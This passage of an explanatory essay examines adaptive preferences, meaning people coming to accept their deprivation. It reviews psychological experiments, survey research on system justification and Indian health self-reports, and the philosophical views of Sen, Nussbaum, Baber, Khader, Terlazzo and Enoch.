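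For Mara's district, the effect of writing may matter more than the lack of an effect from choice. A girl who has to explain to her younger sisters why girls stay at home is doing something like the students' task, and the experiment suggests that being ordered to do it would not keep her opinion from changing. The students wrote for five minutes, though, and she might repeat the explanation for years. If she persuades herself because the arguments are good, her approval is not obviously defective, but it is a problem that she has practised the arguments for only one side.

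### Goals that look out of reach

Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent tested the fable more directly. Sjåstad explained in Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?* that they tested sour grapes against the opposite idea, that failing at something makes it look more desirable. Their paper *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (2020) reports six experiments with 1,304 participants in total. In five, people took a practice round of a cognitive test and randomly received good or poor feedback. The sixth used feedback on academic performance. People told they had done badly expected less happiness from a future top score than those told they had done well, which is consistent with the fable.

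When the experimenters later gave everyone a top score, the people who had failed at first were no less happy with it than the others. Like the fox with the grapes, they had come to expect less enjoyment from success, though their capacity to enjoy it had not changed. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to correct adapted preferences by letting people try what they have dismissed. But these participants already knew what it was like to do well on a test, and Mara has no such memory of school.

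Elster's fox responds to what he believes he can get, so changing the belief alone should change the want. Kay, Jimenez and Jost tested this in the week before the 2000 American presidential election (*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, 2002). They gave 288 people in California a survey that opened with a forecast, supposedly from experts, which varied from person to person between a clear win for Al Gore and a clear win for George W. Bush. They then asked how desirable each man's presidency would be.

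Republicans liked Bush less when he was forecast to lose, and they liked Gore more when he was forecast to win. Kay and colleagues call the second reaction "sweet lemons". Democrats also liked Gore less when he was forecast to lose, but the increase in their liking for Bush when he was forecast to win fell just short of statistical significance. The effects were modest. The reported test statistics imply that the forecast explained roughly 4% of the variation in ratings of Bush and 6% in ratings of Gore, leaving other influences aside, while party explained about 40%.

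A forecast can also give people a reason to change their minds. If experts expect Bush to win, a person may infer that other voters have seen something good in him, and liking him more for that reason is learning, not rationalising. To address this problem, Kay and colleagues ran a second study with 203 Stanford students. They told the students that the university's trustees put the chance of a change in tuition fees at 20%, 50% or 80%, which gave no information about what other students thought. Students rated a very large change as more desirable the likelier it seemed, whether it was a cut or a rise, but likelihood made no difference to their ratings of a small change. Students could still have taken a likely rise as a sign that the university needed the money, but that would not explain why likelihood affected ratings only for large changes.

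In the election study, likelihood also made no difference to independents and undecided voters. If people were just following the crowd, these voters should have changed their views the most. Kay and colleagues conclude that people rationalise an outcome only when they have a stake in it. They cite an earlier experiment by Tom Pyszczynski in which poor odds of winning a lottery made the prize less attractive only if the prize was large.

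This bears on the doubt that sour grapes can explain Mara's attitude to school. Her cousin, like the partisans, had something to lose. Mara never wanted to go, so she was more like the undecided voters, and nothing in these results suggests that the closed school would have changed her mind.

### Whether disadvantaged people defend the system

Some psychologists think a similar process works across whole societies. John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed *system justification theory* in 1994. It holds that people are motivated to see their social order as fair, as well as to think well of themselves and their group. These three motives are compatible for a landowner but conflict for a tenant, and the theory predicts that the tenant will sometimes defend an order that works against him.

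Many researchers have drawn a stronger prediction from system justification theory, that disadvantaged people will defend the system more than advantaged people do because they have more dissonance to relieve. *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?* (Brandt, 2013) tested this prediction, called the status–legitimacy hypothesis, on American and worldwide surveys covering 151,794 people. On average, people of lower status saw the system as less legitimate, or there was practically no difference. A dissonance explanation would suggest that the hypothesis holds better where inequality is high or civil liberties are strong, but it did not clearly do so.

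According to *Revisiting the status-legitimacy hypothesis* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2019), Jost replied that his theory had never included the hypothesis and held only that disadvantaged people also justify the system, not that they justify it more than advantaged people do. But *A cross-cultural test of competing hypotheses about system justification* (Valdes, Liu and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2004 article by Jost and two colleagues that describes the people worst off under the status quo as the most likely to defend it.

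Later tests have mostly contradicted the stronger prediction. Valdes and colleagues found, among 24,009 people in 42 countries, that those with higher socioeconomic status defended the system more, and that people on both the left and the right defended it more when the party they favoured was in power. Buchel and colleagues had reported in 2021 that a survey of 48,802 people in 28 nations supported the hypothesis. Owuamalam, Caricati and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Re-Examining Buchel et al.'s (2021) Test of the Status Legitimacy Hypothesis* and often found the opposite pattern, even in very unequal societies, although greater inequality sometimes narrowed the gap between high- and low-status people.

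The exceptions may be closer to Mara's case. Kesberg, Brandt and colleagues (2023), in *Finding (dis)advantaged system justifiers*, surveyed 5,157 people in four European countries and found one subgroup, about 24%, that fits the theory. Yang and colleagues describe a New Zealand study in which disadvantaged ethnic groups supported the country's ethnic policy more than the advantaged group did, but did not think the political system as a whole was fairer. People may rationalise the arrangement that holds them back while staying critical of the rest of the system. But Luca Caricati looked for the same pattern with income and found that poorer people were more dissatisfied with the income gap.

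Jost's weaker claim is harder to test with surveys like these. Suppose landowners rate the social order 8 out of 10 and tenants rate it 5, but the tenants would have rated it 3 if they had felt no urge to justify it. Adaptation has then raised the tenants' approval by two points, even though they still approve less than the landowners do. The survey can't detect that increase because it records only the 8 and the 5.

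If poorer people instead approve more, adaptation would not be the only explanation either. Valdes and colleagues suggest that poor people in countries such as China, India and Vietnam may support a system because it has recently lifted many people out of extreme poverty, in which case their approval would be a response to evidence.

The surveys count against the most extreme form of the sceptical argument, that people approve of their society however badly it treats them. If people whom a system treats worse tend to approve of it less, their approval is some evidence of how it treats them. But most of the survey questions are about the fairness of society in general. Someone could complain all her life about the government and the rich without ever thinking to question her culture's rules about daughters.

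### Satisfaction during long spells of poverty

Following the same people for years can reveal adaptation that a single survey would miss. In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (2016), the economists Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi tested whether people get used to poverty, using yearly interviews with almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. If people do adapt, their satisfaction with life should fall when they become poor and then recover while they stay poor. Satisfaction did fall, and more so for those in deeper poverty, but it showed little sign of recovery however long they stayed poor.

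This is a problem for the idea that people can adapt to anything, which Holton's first complaint about utilitarianism depends on. But the study measured satisfaction, and the sour-grapes mechanism is about wants. A man might stop wanting a holiday he cannot afford and still be less happy than when he could afford one.

He also remembers being able to afford it. People who become poor as adults can compare their lives with what they had before, and they have better-off neighbours. Conscription also closes off people's options partway through life, and *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the failed dissonance replication, recommends studying it for evidence from outside the laboratory. But conscripts, too, lived differently before their options narrowed. Field studies that show people an alternative to their own customs likewise begin after those customs have shaped them.

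If interviewers had visited Mara every year since childhood, they might have recorded the same level of satisfaction throughout. That could mean she had lost nothing by staying at home, or that she had adapted before the first interview.

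## Sen and Nussbaum on people who accept their deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen thinks that whole populations, not just individuals like Mara, may have got used to hardship before anyone asks how satisfied they are. In his Agnelli Prize speech, published in The New York Review of Books, he argued that people in lasting hardship learn to want little, so anyone who measures their welfare by their desires or pleasures will underestimate the hardship.

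Sen considers it fairly sensible to adapt to deprivation. A landless labourer gains nothing by longing for things she has no prospect of getting, so she keeps her desires in check and takes what joy she can from small mercies. Her food, hours and health stay the same, but she now counts as better off if well-being is measured by satisfied desires. An official with money for one clinic who gave it to the village that complained more might pass over the village that needed it more.

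The labourer need never have wanted anything better. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum points out in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that Sen includes people who have been deprived all their lives, whereas Elster's fox has to want the grapes before he can give them up. Sen's account therefore fits Mara better than Elster's does. It is also compatible with the German finding that people who became poor did not get used to it, since most of them had known life without poverty.

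Sen's main example is rural India, where women had worse health care and nutrition than men. People who doubted the need for reform pointed out that these women did not envy men or see their own position as a painful inequality. Sen agreed that this was largely true at the time, but replied that the women were still less free than men, and that nothing in history suggests women won't value more freedom once they experience it. He made the same reply to people who excused the neglect of primary schools by saying that illiterate Indians were not acutely unhappy about being unable to read. In 1981 only 41% of Indian adults, and 28% of women, could read. Sen thought the claim about their happiness might well be true, but argued that a person who cannot read still lacks every freedom that depends on reading.

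That last argument holds even if no one has adapted. If being unable to read is bad in itself, a survey of people's contentment measures the wrong thing even when everyone answers accurately. Sen must also assume that the labourer's life can go badly in ways she does not mind when he speaks of a "distorted yardstick". Someone who thinks welfare is simply contentment would say that her contentment is real and that the yardstick has measured it correctly.

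### The Indian health surveys

Health is a good test of Sen's claim because doctors can check what people say about it. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed Singur, an area near Calcutta. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*, and Sen later drew attention to the answers of widows and widowers. Widows in India tend to be especially badly off for food and health care, yet Nussbaum reports that 2.5% of the widows surveyed described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 45.6% of the widowers. No widow chose "indifferent", the more subjective of the two words.

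These figures imply that the widowers' odds of reporting poor health were about 33 times the widows'. Some of that gap may come from how surveyors collect answers. In *Morbidity in India since 1944*, Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017) analysed a national survey from 2014 in which the head of the household usually answered for everyone. People who answered for themselves had 1.7 times the odds of having an ailment reported. If relatives answered for the widows of Singur, they may have left out some of the widows' poor health, but an effect of that size would explain little of the gap. The widowers may also have complained more than their health warranted. Nussbaum suggests that people who are used to being looked after feel unusually discontented when the person who looked after them is gone. Comparing widows with married women of the same age would help to separate these explanations.

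Sen's editorial *Health* (2002), in the *British Medical Journal*, compares how much illness people reported in Kerala, Bihar and the United States. Kerala had India's highest literacy and longest life expectancy, about 74 years, but also by far its highest rate of reported illness, even when people of the same age were compared. Bihar had poor schools and clinics and low life expectancy, yet people there reported among the least illness in the country. Americans reported the same illnesses even more often than people in Kerala did. Judged by these reports alone, Bihar would be the healthiest of the three places and the United States the least healthy.

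Sen's explanation is that people who grow up with much disease and few doctors take treatable symptoms to be normal. He makes an exception for sensations, since a doctor cannot sensibly tell someone who feels no pain that she is in pain. His explanation is more about what people know than what they want. A man in Bihar who thinks that everyone coughs after fifty may still badly want to stop coughing. The comparison is good evidence that people's reports depend on their surroundings, but weaker evidence that they have come to want less.

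Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, found that the least educated people in India reported more illness than the most educated in three national surveys from between 1995 and 2004. If deprivation kept people from noticing illness, the least educated should have reported less. According to Srinivasan and colleagues' summary, people with no schooling had about 1.5 times the odds of reporting any illness that the most educated had, and about 2.5 times the odds of having been sick in the previous fifteen days. Subramanian and colleagues concluded that researchers should be less dismissive of what people say about their own health.

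The 2014 data contain both patterns. Srinivasan and colleagues found that people with more than twelve years of schooling had about 41% lower odds of reporting a recent ailment than people with none. But the odds in Bihar were still only about a third of those in Kerala, after allowing for age, education and spending. The two results are compatible if neighbours share a standard for what counts as being ill and different states have different standards. Some invented figures show how this could work:

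| | Actually ill | Share of the ill who recognise it | Report illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bihar, no schooling | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Bihar, schooled | 24% | 25% | 6% |
| Kerala, no schooling | 24% | 75% | 18% |
| Kerala, schooled | 16% | 75% | 12% |

Within each state, people who report more illness are sicker, but the states with more reported illness are healthier. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, provide some independent support for the idea that people judge their health by regional standards. They compared older people's ratings of their own health with more objective signs of illness and disability, and found that region generally affected how women perceived their health.

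People's approval of their culture may work the same way. If the women in Mara's district whose families treat them worst also approve of the rule least, their answers give some indication of who is faring badly under it. But women in the next district may have learned to expect more, so lower approval there would not show that their district treats women worse.

### Comparing reports with clinical tests

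A more direct check is to ask people about a disease and then test them for it. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, used a 2010 survey of 1,149 people aged 45 to 85 in four states. Interviewers asked whether a health professional had ever told them they had high blood pressure, and survey staff then took three readings. Overall, 43% had high blood pressure and 17% said that someone had told them so. Rajasthan and Kerala differed most:

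| | Rajasthan | Kerala |
|---|---|---|
| Had high blood pressure when tested | 47% | 33% |
| Said a professional had told them they had it | 3% | 33% |
| Of those who had it, share who said nobody had told them | 94% | 57% |

This is Sen's pattern again, as Rajasthan had more disease but far fewer reports of it. The tests also help to reconcile his view with the finding about education. Among people with high blood pressure, those who could read were about seven percentage points more likely to know they had it. If the same is true of other illnesses, uneducated people are even sicker, compared with educated people, than their reports suggest.

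The people in Rajasthan may not have adapted to anything, though. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, and someone who has never seen a doctor answers truthfully when she says that no doctor has told her she has it. This kind of error also occurs in rich countries. Onur and Velamuri cite a Canadian study of thirteen conditions in which, for each condition, more than half of the people who had it on record did not report it. The tests show that a great deal of illness goes undiagnosed, but they don't measure whether people would be content with it if they knew.

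Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (2023), in *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, came closer to measuring how much people mind being ill. They asked 2,311 adults in five Indian states to imagine living for ten years in a given state of poor health, and to say how many years of perfect health would be just as good. A person who answers seven gives that health state a value of 0.7. If deprived people had come to expect little from their health, they should have been willing to give up fewer years to improve it. But education and wealth were not among the characteristics that made a difference to the answers, and people with ailments rated the same health states lower than healthy people did.

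Jyani and colleagues conclude that differences in social position do not explain inequalities in self-reported illness, but their experiment doesn't quite support that. They told participants exactly what was wrong with them, so the experiment could not detect a failure to notice illness, which was Sen's explanation for Bihar. The state where participants lived also affected their answers, as it would if standards of health differed by region. The experiment does count against the idea that poor people in general mind illness less.

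### Three cases

Surveys like these cannot show what it is like to accept a hardship. Nussbaum describes women she met in India who had accepted theirs.

Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also that women had to put up with such things because they depended on men and had left their own families to marry. She was terrified about how she would survive if she left. She eventually left, and a later loan from the Self-Employed Women's Association helped her change her life. She now spends much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police.

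Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that gave women the heavier work, paid them less than men and never promoted them. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. According to Nussbaum, she did not complain about any of this or think it wrong, but accepted it as the way things were. She was not meek in general, and Nussbaum calls her a great defender of her bodily integrity.

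In the desert outside Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they had apparently felt no anger about these conditions, and did not think they were malnourished or that their surroundings were unhealthy. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, kept flies off their food and washed more often. When Nussbaum asked what the programme had changed most, they answered together, "We are cleaner now."

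Nussbaum says that such women have two things to learn: that their situation is bad, and that they have a right to a better one. Vasanti already knew that hers was bad. It is worth adding a third thing, knowledge of the facts, because it separates Jayamma from the village women:

| | Knew the relevant facts | Thought the situation bad | Thought she had a right to better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasanti | Yes | Yes | No |
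| Jayamma | Yes | No | No |
| The women near Mahabubnagar | No | No | No |

A nurse could have told the village women something they did not know about their own bodies, but Jayamma already knew that the men earned more for lighter work, because she saw it every day. If she was missing something, it was a judgement about what she saw. She is therefore the closest of the three to Mara, and the hardest to help with information.

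The evidence about Jayamma's judgement is also the weakest. She had said nothing, but a woman who expects to lose her job if she complains may keep quiet whatever she thinks. The account of the village women's earlier views has a different weakness. Nussbaum spoke to them after the programme had already taught them what to think of their old way of life, so the answer they gave in chorus might partly repeat what they had learned.

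Their case shows how a satisfaction survey can mislead. The women were still malnourished but now knew it. Their discontent had, in Nussbaum's words, "gone way up", so an official who judged the programme by their satisfaction would have closed it.

### Between counting every preference and counting none

Nussbaum uses these cases against two views of how a society should choose its basic principles. One is *subjective welfarism*, a name she takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, which holds that all existing preferences count equally and that a society should decide by adding them up in some way. She thinks it comes from a decent motive, respect for people and reluctance to impose anything on them. But it leaves no way to criticise an unjust institution that its victims accept. It implies, for example, that Jayamma's wages should stay as they are if she has accepted them.

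Few economists hold the view in this pure form, and much of Nussbaum's argument is about their attempts to repair it. John Harsanyi proposed to count people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Information would have helped the women near Mahabubnagar, but Vasanti was frightened and dependent, so in her case Harsanyi has to rely on the last condition. Nussbaum objects that once he counts freedom from fear and a sense of one's own worth as parts of a rational state of mind, he is relying on a view about how people ought to live, and can no longer claim to take his standard from their preferences alone.

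The philosopher Richard Brandt tried harder to keep such values out. He proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly considers the facts without pressure, praise or evaluative language. Brandt thought this would remove aversions that people get only from their culture, such as a horror of collecting rubbish or of marrying someone of another race. Nussbaum thinks it would remove too much. An untaught child might feel no disgust at rubbish collectors, but also no aversion to cruelty and no love of free speech. If therapy removed everything Mara had learned from her culture, it would remove her reasons for caring how her daughters fare as well as her opinion of schools.

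Nussbaum thinks Elster needs a view about what matters, too. Many children want to fly, and she herself wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. People drop such wishes when they see they can't fulfil them, much as the fox gave up the grapes, and are probably better off for it. Elster wanted to say that something worse had happened to people under feudalism who did not aspire to political equality. Nussbaum agrees, but thinks it is worse because people have a right to political equality and not to sing at the opera. Her view is close to Dorsey's, that adaptation itself is not the problem.

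The opposite view, which Nussbaum calls *platonism* though she doubts Plato held it, is that people's desires have no bearing on what is good for them. Someone has to establish what is good by independent argument, and may then override people's wants as far as the argument requires. Nussbaum sympathises with the concern for justice behind this view, but thinks the view shows contempt for what people learn from their own lives. On this view, it would be irrelevant that the women near Mahabubnagar are glad of the changes and would not go back.

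Nussbaum's own proposal starts from a list of central *capabilities*, things that every citizen should be able to do or be, including health, bodily integrity, political liberty and the use of practical reason. On her view, a society settling its basic principles should disregard habitual preferences for going without something on the list, but count equally habitual preferences for having it. This difference in treatment would be arbitrary if the problem with adapted preferences were how people formed them. Nussbaum can defend it only because she judges the preferences by what they are for.

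The list sets out what governments should make possible, but people remain free not to use it. Under such principles, Mara could turn down a literacy class at forty, and officials would have to accept her decision. Her approval of the rule would not be a reason to deny her daughters a school. In effect, Nussbaum gives people's preferences considerable authority over how they live under the basic principles, but much less over what those principles are.

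### What informed desire can add

Desire still plays some part in how Nussbaum chooses principles. She wants to know what people from many cultures would choose if they were well informed, safe from intimidation and able to talk as equals, and their answers can correct the list. She once treated property as a mere means to other things, partly because she associated property rights with American libertarians. She gave it a more prominent place after women in India told her how much holding land in their own names mattered to them. She is less confident about including a relationship with animals and nature, which Scandinavian colleagues insisted on but some South Asian participants considered a romantic extravagance when people were suffering.

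Informed desire also gives the list limited support. Political principles are easier to justify if people can go on living with them, and Nussbaum thinks respecting people includes giving weight to what they want. She points out that the changes she saw went only one way. Women who learned to read did not want to become illiterate again, which by Elster's test suggests that they had learned something rather than merely got used to it. Some women do return to the veil or give up paid work, but Nussbaum replies that they are choosing how to live and seldom want the choice taken from others. Her example is Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up the veil but vehemently opposed a campaign to make it compulsory.

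This is weaker confirmation than it may appear. Nussbaum concedes that drawing on women in self-help groups gave her story an optimistic slant. She also acknowledges that her conditions for an informed desire overlap with the list. If equality is a ground rule of a discussion, it is not surprising that the participants favour it, and the outcome may already be settled against a woman who believes that daughters should defer to their fathers. The consultation did change Nussbaum's mind about property, but she cannot treat the resulting agreement as independent evidence for the values that shaped the discussion.

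Nussbaum answers the more drastic worry that culture forms desire completely, in which case any regime could justify itself by the desires it had created. She thinks human beings have wants that culture can blunt but not remove, and cites the ancient philosopher Sextus Empiricus's remark that no argument can convince a hungry person that she is not hungry. This is convincing about food and physical safety but less so about schooling, since a girl who has never seen a book does not feel the lack of one as she would feel hunger.

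Nussbaum also denies that it is colonialist to find adaptive preferences in a subordinated group. In a British prison, Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, wrote that most Indians had come to accept British rule as natural and had developed the mentality of servants in a country house. He saw this as a reason for independence, which shows that identifying adaptive preferences can help the people who have them. But Nehru wrote "we" and was describing a habit of mind that he and his readers could look for in themselves, whereas the officials who ran Canada's residential schools were judging Indigenous parents, whose culture they did not share.

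### Baber's reply

The philosopher Harriet Baber thinks that Nussbaum's cases do not undermine the view that people are better off when they get what they prefer. In *Adaptive Preference* (2007), she argues that the women Nussbaum describes are making the best of the few options they have, and do not prefer their condition to a better one. According to Baber, we think they are badly off precisely because they would choose to live differently if they had other options and knew about them.

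Baber's point holds only if people can rank options they do not have. A person's choices show only how she ranks the options she has. Suppose Vasanti ranks a life without violence first, a violent marriage second and destitution third. If only the last two are open to her, she will stay with her husband. Her staying does not show that she prefers being beaten to not being beaten. Someone who believes in satisfying preferences can say that her strongest preference is unsatisfied.

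This fits Vasanti very well, since by Nussbaum's own account she wanted the violence to stop. It also fits Jayamma's attitude to her wages. Nothing suggests she would have refused equal pay, and a person can want more money without having a view on whether her employer owes it to her. It is less certain that this fits her life at home, where Nussbaum says she did not yearn for any other arrangement. Baber could reply that Jayamma had never had a real offer of one.

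For the women near Mahabubnagar, Baber has to rely on what they would have preferred if they had known more. Before the programme they were not asking for clean water. Presumably they wanted to be well and did not want their children to fall ill, but did not know that the water affected their health. Nussbaum makes a similar distinction in discussing women who choose to get little education: a woman's wish for a good life may be sound even if her idea of how to get one rests on false beliefs. On that reading, the village women's basic preferences had not adapted. But an official who counted only the preferences they expressed would still have left the water as it was, so Nussbaum's objection to subjective welfarism still holds.

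Sen's criticism of surveys also still holds. A widow in Singur may have much preferred good health to the health she had. If the surveyor asked only how she was, and she said she was well, the survey did not record that preference. Baber defends the importance of what people prefer, which differs from how satisfied they say they are. Her argument suggests that an official should ask people what they would take if offered it, and make sure they know the options.

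Baber also argues that people in deprived circumstances who really do acquire a taste for something others think bad are typically better off when they get it. This does not settle Mara's case. She has thought about schools and still prefers keeping girls at home to sending them, but that preference is about her daughters' lives, and satisfying it might be good for her and bad for them. It also rests partly on her belief that girls who study marry late or badly. If the belief is false, she is in the same position as the village women with their water. But it may well be true, because families in the district look down on educated girls. In that case Mara is making the best of few options for her daughters, and she might choose differently if her neighbours did.

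## What makes an adapted preference suspect

Baber defended the women Nussbaum met by denying that most of their preferences had adapted. But some preferences do adapt, and everyone stops wanting some things they cannot have, so a critic of adapted preferences has to say which ones are a problem. Philosophers have given many answers, and according to *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021), the number of rival explanations shows that there is no consensus.

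Three cases are useful for testing each answer. A young footballer hopes to play professionally, learns that he is not good enough, and comes to prefer coaching. A mother eats last and goes hungry so that her husband and sons can have more than they need, because she thinks this is what a good mother does. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes another mother, who marries her ten-year-old daughter to a man with a steady income. She knows how child marriage harms girls and does not think it good, but she cannot feed her daughter, and the girl's survival depends on the marriage.

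Most people would worry about both mothers and not about the footballer, although he has plainly changed his wants to suit his prospects.

### Adapting and settling for second best

The philosopher David Enoch points out in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020) that many supposed examples of adaptive preferences involve no adaptation. He imagines a teenager who ranks composing first among careers, philosophy second and law third. She learns that she will never write great music and goes into philosophy. If she still ranks composing first, only her options have changed. She has adapted only if she now prefers philosophy to composing, and would choose it even if she could become a great composer. If she became less keen on composing after learning that composers lead lonelier lives than she had thought, that would not be adaptation either, because she would have learned about a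 drawback of the career.

By this standard, the mother who marries off her daughter has not adapted her preferences, since she would keep the girl at home if she could feed her. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* also concludes that forced trade-offs like hers are not adaptive preferences, and gives two practical reasons for the distinction. First, the remedy is different, because this mother needs food rather than a change of mind. Second, treating her choice as a sign of a distorted preference risks *testimonial injustice*, which is giving someone's word less credit than it deserves because of a prejudice about them.

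The other two may or may not have adapted. Suppose the footballer would now turn down a professional contract, and the mother who eats last would refuse an equal share of the food. Suppose also that each came to feel this way because the alternative was unavailable to them.

### Khader on basic flourishing

The philosopher Serene Khader judges such preferences mainly by what they do to a person's life. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she calls a preference *inappropriately adaptive* if it meets three conditions:

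1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it in conditions that do not favour basic flourishing.
3. We believe she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it critically and lived in conditions that favour flourishing more.

In her review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ann Cudd notes that Khader avoids saying the conditions *cause* the preference, because Khader does not want to portray people as mere victims of their circumstances.

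The footballer's preference fails the first condition, since coaches can flourish. The hungry mother's preference meets the first two if she is malnourished and grew up in a household that fed its women poorly. The third condition, that she might be persuaded to change her mind, is a prediction and could be wrong. It would be hard to keep believing it if she ate properly for a year, talked the matter over with other women and still thought that mothers should go hungry. Khader admits that people who really do not prefer to flourish are the difficult cases for her theory.

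Khader wants public institutions to respond to inappropriately adaptive preferences with what she calls *deliberative perfectionism*. *Perfectionism* is the view that some things are good for people whatever they think of them. Officials begin with an intentionally vague and minimal idea of flourishing, which Khader believes is not specific to any culture. They then work out with the women what flourishing requires there and how to change conditions to provide it. An aid worker talking to the hungry mother might start from the idea that people need enough to eat and ask what stops her from eating enough. She might answer that her mother-in-law serves the food, or that the neighbours judge a mother by what she gives up. The first answer would suggest changing who serves the meals, and the second would suggest talking with her about whether she would want the same for her daughter.

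Khader thinks that people with adaptive preferences still want some of the things that are good for them, so the aid worker may find something to build on. Jayamma, who accepted unequal pay but fiercely defended her bodily integrity, fits this description. Khader contrasts her view with those of Sen, Nussbaum and others, but Cudd doubts that they ever overlooked the point.

Khader also denies that inappropriately adaptive preferences show a lack of autonomy. One of her reasons is that institutions that believed they did would encourage people to abandon their existing values. Cudd objects that this infers what preferences are like from how people should be treated. It may be wrong or useless to tell the hungry mother to give up her culture's idea of a good mother, but that does not show that her preference is autonomous.

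The mother who marries off her daughter illustrates another of Cudd's objections. Khader allows that someone can have an inappropriately adaptive preference and still choose rationally, in which case institutions should change only her conditions. Cudd asks why we should call such a preference adaptive if nothing is wrong with it. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* takes Khader's classification to include forced trade-offs, but this mother doesn't need persuading, because she would choose differently as soon as she had food.

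### Terlazzo on respect

Rosa Terlazzo (2014) argues in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* that a state shows some people too little respect if it relies on an official idea of the good life. She directs the argument at Nussbaum but says that it applies to Khader too. She distinguishes two kinds of respect that a state owes its citizens. *Primary recognition respect* means letting people live by their own convictions. A state that follows Nussbaum can show this respect, because nobody has to use the opportunities on her list. *Secondary recognition respect* means treating people as authorities on their own good. A state denies them this if it declares their considered convictions about the good to be false, even if it leaves them free to act on those convictions.

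Terlazzo holds states to a stricter standard than private citizens, who may think their neighbours are wrong about how to live. She accepts some laws that people dislike, such as the American rule that each state has two senators, which lets people who disagree share a political life without implying that anyone is mistaken about what matters. But if a state counts literacy as part of a fully human life, it implies that Mara, who sees no value in schooling for women, does not understand what makes her own life human. Following Rawls, Terlazzo argues that people need to be able to see their own idea of a good life as worth pursuing, and that this is hard when their state regards it as false.

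Nussbaum later presented her list as something that citizens with different ideas of the good could all accept for political purposes. Terlazzo thinks that Nussbaum's account of capabilities makes the list perfectionist again. To be able to read, a person needs books and must have learned how to read, and Nussbaum calls the learned part an *internal capability*. Some internal capabilities seem to require valuing something. A man brought up to think only of himself is, in a sense, unable to care for other people, even if there are people around him to care for. If so, anyone who sees no value in an item on the list may count as lacking the capability for it, and her opinion may count as a symptom of that lack.

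Suppose another woman went to school and then came to share Mara's opinion that girls should not. On one reading of Nussbaum, that woman's opinion is not adaptive, because she had the opportunity she rejects, but Mara's is. Mara's opinion will remain adaptive until she comes to value schooling, and then she will have given it up. However carefully she reconsiders, her opinion can never have the same standing as the other woman's. Terlazzo says this adds insult to injury, since people who have already suffered deprivation also lose their authority to disagree.

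Terlazzo suggests instead calling a preference adaptive if the person who holds it would be very unlikely to want it after careful reflection in better circumstances. Officials could still use a list like Nussbaum's to find places where people have had little room to reconsider, but not to decide which of their conclusions are mistaken. If the hungry mother would still want to eat last after reflecting in better circumstances, her preference would not be adaptive.

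This is close to keeping Khader's third condition and dropping her first, so Khader and Terlazzo may disagree less about which people to worry about than about what an official may tell them. Terlazzo's suggestion also depends on a prediction, and somebody has to decide which circumstances are better. If the better circumstances include schooling, Mara could object that the test is biased, since she thinks school gives girls the wrong values.

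### Enoch on injustice and consent

Enoch thinks some adaptive preferences are suspect because their history makes them less autonomous. He distinguishes two values that people call autonomy. *Sovereignty* is having the last word on a matter, and *nonalienation* is living by one's own deep commitments. The hungry mother may have the last word on what she eats, but it is less clear that the commitment she acts on is her own.

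Enoch proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if unjust conditions shaped it "in the appropriate way". He defines unjust conditions as those that "violate the rights or entitlements of the relevant agent". False beliefs or inner conflict can also make a preference less autonomous, so he does not offer his proposal as a definition of autonomy.

Enoch argues for this criterion partly by rejecting two alternatives. One is that a preference is autonomous if the person endorses it. The hungry mother may endorse hers completely, and even be glad to be someone who thinks this way, but Enoch takes this as a sign of how deep her oppression goes. The other is that some preferences are nonautonomous because of their content. Enoch replies that a woman might go hungry out of pure love in a society where nobody expected it, and he sees no failure of autonomy there. He adds that if someone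 used unjust means to replace people's bad preferences with good ones, the new preferences would still not be autonomous.

The phrase "in the appropriate way" excludes some cases in which an injustice leads to a preference. Suppose a kidnapper locks someone in a room with a piano for years, and the victim comes to love playing it. The kidnapping helped to cause this love, but Enoch does not think it makes the preference less autonomous, because the injustice is incidental to the preference. He admits that he cannot say exactly which causes are appropriate. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played. He thinks people can later make a preference caused by injustice their own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway.

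Enoch thinks consent may lose some of its force when it comes from a preference shaped by injustice, since consent matters mainly because autonomy does. If the would-be composer gives away her instruments because she found that she lacked talent, whoever takes them does nothing wrong, but if she does so because someone lied to her about her talent, her permission may not fully count. Likewise, respect for the hungry mother's nonalienation gives others less reason, or perhaps none, to leave her choice alone.

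Enoch calls this conclusion dangerous and limits it. A lack of autonomy is never in itself a reason to interfere, and there may be reasons not to. Interventions are expensive and tend to succeed only partly, and overriding the mother would violate her sovereignty. Outsiders also often cannot tell whether someone's preferences have adapted or she is making the best of bad options.

People who choose the best of several bad options keep the usual protection against interference. A mother who marries off her daughter so that the girl won't go hungry consents to the marriage, but not to having only those two options. An official who banned the marriage without feeding the girl would take away the family's best option. But the choice mainly affects the daughter, so the mother's autonomy cannot be the only consideration.

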